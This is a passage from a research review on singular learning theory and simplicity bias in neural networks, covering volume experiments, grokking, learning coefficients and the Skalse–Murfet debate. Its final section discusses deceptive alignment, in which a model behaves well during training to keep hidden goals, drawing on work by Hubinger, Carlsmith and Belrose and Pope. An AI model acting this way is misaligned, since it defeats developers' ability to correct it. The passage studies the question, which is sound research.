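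Later experiments gave conflicting results, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that guess and check generalised worse than SGD, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation. They used at most 32 training examples with two classes, because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with the number of examples, and fitting 32 labels by chance would take about four billion. Entao Yang and colleagues instead used methods from molecular dynamics, with much larger training sets. In many of their models, typical networks with a low training loss generalised as well as networks trained with SGD or better, though in one case this advantage disappeared for wide networks.

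Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images of digits or clothing. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk is more likely to move to combinations with low estimated counts, and each visit raises the estimate for that combination. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

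Networks trained by gradient descent generalised better than typical random networks that fitted the same data, but their advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more when data are plentiful. The shrinking gap is only moderate evidence for this, because two different learners can approach the same accuracy as they get more data. The networks also had binary weights, so they have no learning coefficient and the results concern only volume.

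Theorems support both sides of the dispute. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely reproduces the true function, the large network's error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The proof builds so many large networks from the small one that they outweigh those that fit the data but generalise poorly. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order Wε, so at a width of 1,000 even 1% of wrong labels makes it useless.

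*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows. Gradient descent generalises well throughout, so in wide models of this kind good generalisation depends on the optimiser.

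### Transitions towards more complex solutions

Volume experiments compare the end points of many runs, but an experiment can also follow a single run as it moves from one solution to another. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network small enough to calculate its learning coefficients. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Its weights form six arrows in a plane, one for each input. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The hexagon solution uses all six inputs.

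| Solution | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a positive constant output for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the asymptotic formula can work at quite small sample sizes.

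They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points. The loss stayed level near the same kinds of solution and dropped abruptly between them, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. The longest sequence went from four-cornered solutions to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a constant output. They never observed a transition from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior already favours the hexagon at this sample size. The hexagon has the same learning coefficient as the last solution in that sequence and a lower loss, so the trade-off between loss and complexity can't explain why training didn't reach it. A large distance or a barrier of high loss between the two solutions could explain it.

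Chen and colleagues propose that every transition during training has a corresponding transition in the posterior, though the reverse may not hold. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two.

The rising LLC is weaker evidence that SGD prefers simplicity. In this model, a better fit requires more constraints on the weights, so any method that gradually lowers the loss would probably show the same rise. The researchers also started their runs either near a simple four-cornered solution or at samples from the posterior for only 100 data points, so the low complexity at the start was partly a result of the design.

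Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific prediction in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs, generated with noise from eight hidden coefficients that came from a fixed set of M tasks. The transformer had to infer the coefficients from earlier pairs to predict the next output. It could use ridge regression, which works for any coefficients, or memorise the M tasks and average them according to how well each fits the sequence. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but the gap shrinks as M grows.

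With very few tasks, the networks went straight to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. With 362 or more tasks, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

The LLC estimates partly explain this pattern. The estimate for the memorising solution rose with M and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary solution first appeared. This is better evidence than a rising LLC within one run, because the theory predicts when the temporary solution should appear. But Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of ridge regression in networks trained on many tasks, not in the runs where it was temporary. The estimate for the memorising solution also stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because the networks only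 partly implemented that solution.

The theory also predicts that networks should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorising for any finite M, since memorising always has the lower loss. The networks with 362 or more tasks never made this switch. Carroll and colleagues consider whether limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between SGD and the posterior could explain this, but they don't reach a conclusion.

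### Grokking as a fall in complexity

Grokking is a delayed switch from memorising to generalising. The trade-off that Carroll and colleagues describe does not cover it, because complexity falls during the switch while the training loss stays near zero.

Cullen and colleagues studied grokking in networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Their main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, and 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC peaked while the networks still failed on new sums, then fell as validation accuracy rose. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall, so a better fit to the training data is unlikely to explain it. Total curvature (the trace of the Hessian) also peaked before the networks generalised, but it later rose again while the LLC kept falling, so the LLC estimate must have measured something besides total curvature.

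These results are consistent with a preference for low learning coefficients, but training also used a small amount of weight decay, which alone could have moved the networks away from memorisation. The posterior also doesn't explain why the networks memorised first. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the timing as a question about optimisation.

Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not show that the generalising solution has the lower coefficient. For the main experiment, the formulas give a value between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorisation and about 80,900 for the generalising solution. These values are not directly comparable, because the formula for memorisation holds the input weights fixed and the other lets all weights vary. Cullen and colleagues point out that the value for the generalising solution would be lower if the solution effectively used fewer distinct hidden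 units. For that value to fall below the upper value for memorisation, the solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 units.

Networks of every width generalised, but the measured LLC of the final networks grew in proportion to their width. Cullen and colleagues infer that the wider networks are not just small ones with redundant units added.

### Choosing between two rules at equal loss

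In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the learning coefficients of two rival solutions. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets, following an experiment by Li and colleagues. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an incorrect order. Two rules therefore classify every training example correctly. The Nested rule checks the order, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the numbers. Testing a network on the missing strings shows which rule it has learned, because only Equal-Count accepts them.

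Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training string more weight would change the LLC of each solution, a response they call a susceptibility. The estimates implied that "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, would raise the LLC of Nested. Wang and Murfet expected "almost equal" strings to raise the LLC of Equal-Count. These strings have two brackets too many of one kind and usually close brackets before opening them. Both rules reject both types of string, so adding them to the data does not make either rule fit better than the other.

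They generated more strings of each type, measured the LLCs of existing networks on the new data, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | LLC compared with the original data | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for Nested, nearly unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

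In both cases, the networks shifted towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. This is the most direct evidence so far that the LLC helps predict which solution training finds. The second change was meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but it made Nested simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

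The added strings might also have slowed the learning of Nested regardless of their effect on the LLC, because a network that learns Nested has to detect an error that appears only at the very end of an "almost nested" string. A useful control would add strings that are just as hard to learn but have the same predicted effect on both LLCs.

The results for the original data are difficult to reconcile with exact sampling from the posterior. If each network followed one rule perfectly, a mean accuracy of 0.310 would mean that 31% had learned Nested. Under such sampling, the free energies of the two rules would then have to differ by only 0.8 nats. With 10,000 data points, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient alone contributes 9.2 nats, so the other terms would have to cancel it almost exactly. Li and colleagues found that the proportions also depend on the architecture, regularisation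 and random initialisation. The LLC may therefore affect how often networks learn each rule without determining which rule a particular network learns.

### The simplest feature and a better one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. In one of their artificial data sets, each example had 50 features. A single threshold on the first feature separated the classes perfectly. Each of the other 49 features also separated them perfectly, but required four thresholds because the classes alternated along it in five bands.

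The trained networks used only the first feature. Randomising it reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising all the others had no effect. Each feature alone was enough to fit the artificial data perfectly, so this experiment again compares solutions that fit equally well. When images combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

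In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature less reliable. For 10% of examples it carried no information about the class, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 95% accurate. Each of the other features, now with seven bands, still determined the class exactly. The networks continued to rely on the unreliable feature and reached about 94% to 95% accuracy on new data, although they could learn the seven-band features perfectly when the unreliable one was absent. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

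Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent produces this preference in networks with one hidden layer, for a simplified version of the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias more generally in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and established that such networks have it under that definition.

The number of boundary pieces is neither a learning coefficient nor a program length, so it is unclear whether the posterior would favor a different feature. With 10,000 training examples, the unreliable feature leaves about 1,000 labels unexplained, which adds about 693 nats to the total log loss. Ignoring bounded terms, the posterior would favor an accurate feature unless its learning coefficient were higher by more than about 75. The difference could be that large, because a boundary with six pieces may need several hidden units, each with 50 input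 weights. With 50,000 examples, the difference would have to exceed about 320. Repeating the experiment with larger training sets could therefore show whether gradient descent still selects the unreliable feature at sizes where the posterior would favor an accurate one.

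## The dispute over what singular learning theory says about simple algorithms

Some researchers credit singular learning theory with explaining why neural networks learn simple algorithms. Their argument has four premises:

1. Gradient descent chooses among solutions roughly as the Bayesian posterior does.
2. When solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lowest learning coefficient λ.
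3. A low λ marks a simple algorithm.
4. The effect is large at the amounts of data that engineers actually use.

To explain why networks generalise, one also has to assume that real tasks have simple solutions.

FAR.AI published Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) with a summary stating that the theory explains generalisation through degeneracy. Most participants in the dispute are more cautious. They accept Watanabe's proof that the posterior favours low λ in the limit of unlimited data, but disagree about the other premises. Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), accepts that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling but denies that the theory links λ to simplicity. Murfet, a leading advocate of the theory, is less sure about gradient descent, and told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (May 2024)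 that nobody had rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Dmitry Vaintrob doubts both that step and the size of the effect.

### Skalse's criticism

Watanabe's theorems take the parameter–function map as given. Skalse argues that they cannot explain why networks favour functions that suit real tasks, because this preference depends on the map and the prior. Skalse adds that classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation with enough data, so the puzzle is why networks generalise well from small data sets, where a theory of the large-data limit is least helpful.

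Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to x⁴, where each coefficient is a product of parameters. In the arrangement that Skalse's later correction implies, the constant term is a product of five parameters and the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both pass through the point (1, 1). More directions in parameter space leave x⁴ unchanged than leave the constant function unchanged, so Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lower λ.

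That conclusion is not quite right, because both functions have λ = 5/2 if the inputs can distinguish them. Each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ, whether its product has to equal 0 or 1. The multiplicity is 7 for the constant function and 11 for x⁴, so at a million data points the penalty is about 10 nats lower for x⁴ than for the constant function.

A model with one parameter gives Skalse's point a firmer basis:

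f(x) = x⁴ + u³(1 − x⁴).

Here u = 0 gives x⁴ and u = 1 gives the constant function 1. The excess loss behaves like u⁶ near u = 0, so λ = 1/6 there, and like (u − 1)² near u = 1, where λ = 1/2. Every value of u fits the point (1, 1). If u is uniform between −2 and 2, u³ is about 65 times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 as within 0.01 of 1. With Gaussian output noise, the model meets Watanabe's conditions and still favours x⁴, the more complicated function.

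In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does take the map into account, since λ depends on the map, the prior and the data distribution. This is correct but does not answer the criticism, because the theorems do not show which maps give useful functions a low λ, even though one can calculate λ from a given map.

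Skalse's explanation is that neural networks map exponentially more parameters to functions with short programs, and that gradient descent resembles random sampling among the parameters that fit the data. This explanation does not need λ. One commenter replied that complex functions have low probability under every simple map, including polynomial fits that generalise badly. Networks would have to differ from polynomial fits in which simple functions they assign low probability to, and neither Skalse's account nor singular learning theory explains that difference.

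### Murfet's reply and the choice of yardstick

Murfet responded by separating two questions. The first is how models with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, even though the Bayesian information criterion penalises every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first but is far from answering the second. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism.

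Murfet still sees progress in the way the theory narrows the problem. For a parameter drawn from the posterior, the average loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution itself. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much draws from the posterior disagree about individual data points. The open question is then why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Murfet also conceded that popular articles had led readers to think the theory had already answered it.

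Several replies rejected Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of simplicity. Murfet described it as the information needed to specify a program from scratch, whereas λ is the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right. Another commenter argued that a theory of deep learning should predict what networks do, so it counts in singular learning theory's favour if they learn functions with low λ instead of functions with short programs. Skalse admitted using the term "Kolmogorov complexity" loosely, but maintained that networks generalise because real tasks tend to have short programs. Skalse presented this as an assumption about the world, not a theorem.

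PAC-Bayes bounds partly support the replies, because they guarantee low error from prior mass alone, without reference to program length. But if "simple" just means "low λ", the premise that low λ marks a simple algorithm is true by definition, and the argument no longer concerns programs or readable mechanisms. Under any other meaning, the link between low λ and simplicity has to be established for real networks.

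The most promising way to link singular learning theory to simplicity is to measure simplicity by network size. One commenter considered a network with four hidden neurons learning from data generated by a network with three. The spare neuron leaves some weights free, which lowers the learning coefficient λ. The upper bounds on λ for tanh and ReLU networks make this precise. Skalse objected that the argument assumes the network's inductive bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well.

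The remaining disagreement is narrower than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the articles that Skalse criticised, calls the polynomial example pathological and expects λ and program length to correlate in practice. Skalse agrees on both points but denies that the theory explains the correlation.

### What the theory adds to counting parameters

In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil (2023) proposes an explanation of simplicity bias that doesn't rely on singularities. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has finitely many parameter settings. Erdil defines a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of the share of settings that compute it. If gradient descent behaves like Langevin dynamics, it finds a function with probability proportional to this share times exp(−βL), where L is the function's loss and β depends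 on the learning rate. This resembles Solomonoff's theory if the complexity roughly matches program length, as Erdil expects for sufficiently flexible architectures.

A commenter replied that counting can show which function is likely but not which parameters. In the network with output w₁w₂x and a true function of zero, every point on the two axes gives the same function. According to singular learning theory, the posterior concentrates near the point where the axes cross. Erdil saw no benefit in knowing this, since the function is the same everywhere on the axes. The commenter suggested that it matters if training stops early. For example, an error of 0.1 in each weight makes the product 0.01 at the crossing but 0.11 at (0, 1).

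However, the concentration is extremely slow. Suppose both weights have a uniform prior from −1 to 1. Among the parameters with an excess loss of at most 10⁻⁶, only 42% have both weights between −0.1 and 0.1. That share reaches 90% when the limit on excess loss is about 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to roughly 10³⁹ data points. Skalse had made a similar objection about a random walk on a surface with crossing valleys.

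Another commenter saw no reason why gradient descent should move towards such crossings, and in this example it generally does not reach the crossing. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts at (0.8, 0.6) ends at about (0.53, 0). Only runs that start with weights of equal size reach the crossing. The noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) might then push the weights along the axis towards the crossing, because the curvature is lowest there, but this mechanism would differ from the posterior's concentration in regions with more volume.

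Erdil also tested the Langevin picture by calculating the learning rate at which SGD would match a Bayesian update on the whole data set. This rate is about 2Nb/D, where N is the number of weights, b is the number of tokens per batch and D is the number of training tokens. With 20 training tokens per weight and a million tokens per batch, it is about 100,000, while practical learning rates are usually far below 1. Erdil concluded that the Langevin picture is probably missing something important.

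### Whether the effect is large at real data sizes

Singular learning theory (SLT) takes the limit of unlimited data while holding the number of parameters fixed. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that modern networks have so many parameters that the formula's errors could remain large for any realistic amount of data. The limit also requires exact singularities, which small imperfections usually destroy.

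For example, K = w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but K = w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w² has λ = 1/2. The two losses give almost the same volumes until the tolerance falls to about 10⁻¹². So an effective exponent of 1/4 describes the second model much better than its true λ does, up to about a trillion data points.

Vaintrob gives two cases in which the theory's prediction fails. In one, networks learn modular addition with the squared loss. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts their free energy, and its predictions match experiments. The leading term comes from how the weights of many neurons are distributed, not from a singularity, and its coefficient need not be rational, although λ must be.

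The other case is factorising a weight matrix into two smaller matrices. The known formula for λ treats some of the matrix's singular values as exactly zero and the rest as clearly larger. In trained networks, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 1,000th value is still 6% of the first, so there is no clear gap. Vaintrob reports that setting the small values to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

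Vaintrob nevertheless values many of the experiments and regards them as measurements of free energy and related quantities that do not depend on the singular limit. Murfet considers the accuracy of the limit an empirical question and cites the toy model of superposition, where the formula worked with only a few hundred data points. In the interview with Filan, Murfet said it was still unclear whether the predicted phase transitions matter in very large models.

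### Deep learning as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning searches for simple programs of this kind. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who worked out how particular networks compute their answers. A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 places numbers on circles and adds their angles. The image classifier InceptionV1 recognises cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Furman also notes that networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations.

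These findings are good evidence that networks can learn algorithms, but they do not establish that the algorithms are the simplest available or have a low λ. Furman says weight decay causes the eventual switch to the circular algorithm, and presents the general preference for simplicity as a hypothesis.

Furman identifies two unsolved problems. The first is that programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so there is no obvious point on a path between two networks where one program becomes another. Degeneracies may help define such a change, since a neuron that never fires makes the network effectively smaller. The second is how a local search could find simple programs when known program search methods take exponential time.

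In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman suggests that SGD has difficulty leaving degenerate regions because the gradient vanishes along degenerate directions. That could explain why training stays in these regions, but small gradients also slow the approach to them.

One reader objected that all networks with the same architecture have the same description length, so the hypothesis must concern simple functions. Furman answered that gradient descent depends on how a network implements a function. Two networks can compute the same function but have different neighbours in parameter space, and therefore develop differently in further training.

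Furman guesses that a Bayesian account gives about 80% of the explanation. Pseudorandom functions are an example of what it misses. Their programs are short enough to fit in a network's weights, so a Bayesian learner could identify such a function from fairly few examples, but gradient descent cannot do so in a reasonable time unless the underlying cryptography is insecure.

Lucius and colleagues had debated a similar case. Lucius argued that simple functions occupy exponentially more volume in parameter space, as they do in the space of programs. Dmitry replied that a network can learn a solution only if a series of small changes leads to it from a typical starting point. Dmitry thought that the solutions the posterior prefers can't be learned this way for any interesting real task. Networks trained on group operations, for instance, find more modular solutions than the optimum. Lucius agreed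 and described the volume argument as a simplified first approximation.

Kaarel questioned whether Bayesian learning with networks generalises well. Nobody has worked out whether a uniform prior over Boolean circuits favours simple ones, or how such a prior relates to a prior over weights. A tentative calculation suggested that infinitely wide networks learn Boolean functions in a way closer to fitting polynomials. If so, an explanation of generalisation must identify what distinguishes good architectures, which Skalse also demanded.

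### Simplicity in arguments about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend, and behaves well during training so that training will not change those goals. Several arguments about whether training produces such models rely on claims about simplicity.

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares models that behave equally well in training. An aligned model has to represent the intended goals or a reliable pointer to them. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it infers that good behaviour serves that goal. Hubinger argues that deception is likely if training reliably selects the simplest model. A preference for fast computation would make deception less likely, because deception takes extra reasoning.

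This argument requires a measure of how briefly a network can encode an internal algorithm. The learning coefficient λ is a natural candidate, because it can differ between models with the same training loss. But the theorem of Clift and colleagues gives only an upper bound on λ for short programs, and only for noisy Turing machines. Ranking two programs also requires a lower bound for the longer one. The Hamming code example shows that the longer code can have the lower coefficient.

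Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes an algorithm's length in a programming language from the number of parameters a network needs to encode it. Carlsmith focuses on the number of parameters and doubts that a simpler goal saves many, because a capable model already represents many possible goals and only has to point to one of them. Choosing among a million concepts, for example, takes about 20 bits.

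Of these measures, the number of parameters is the closest to λ, because each weight that must have a precise value adds at most ½. Suppose an aligned goal requires ten more such weights than a deceptive one. With a million data points, the λ log n term alone could make the posterior favour the deceptive goal by up to 69 nats. That would be decisive if training sampled exactly from the posterior. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiments suggest that it does not, so we cannot tell from a small difference in λ which kind of model training will produce.

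Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) criticises the related argument that deception is likely because so many goals would lead to it. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that networks should always overfit, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Hubinger replied that one should count programs instead of functions. Memorising data takes many bits, so a count of programs does not predict overfitting.

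Hubinger's reply applies to networks only if parameter volume favours short programs. This assumption is close to Bushnaq's second conjecture, which Bushnaq himself expects to fail for many architectures. Counting parameters directly avoids the assumption, but then what matters is the total posterior mass of deceptive and aligned models, which λ alone does not determine.

The nearest measurement may be Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for a "poisoned" image classifier, but that network had no goals to hide.

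There seems to be no published comparison of local learning coefficients between deceptive and aligned models with equal training loss. Researchers could attempt one by adapting the bracket experiments, replacing the two rules with aligned and deceptive behaviour.
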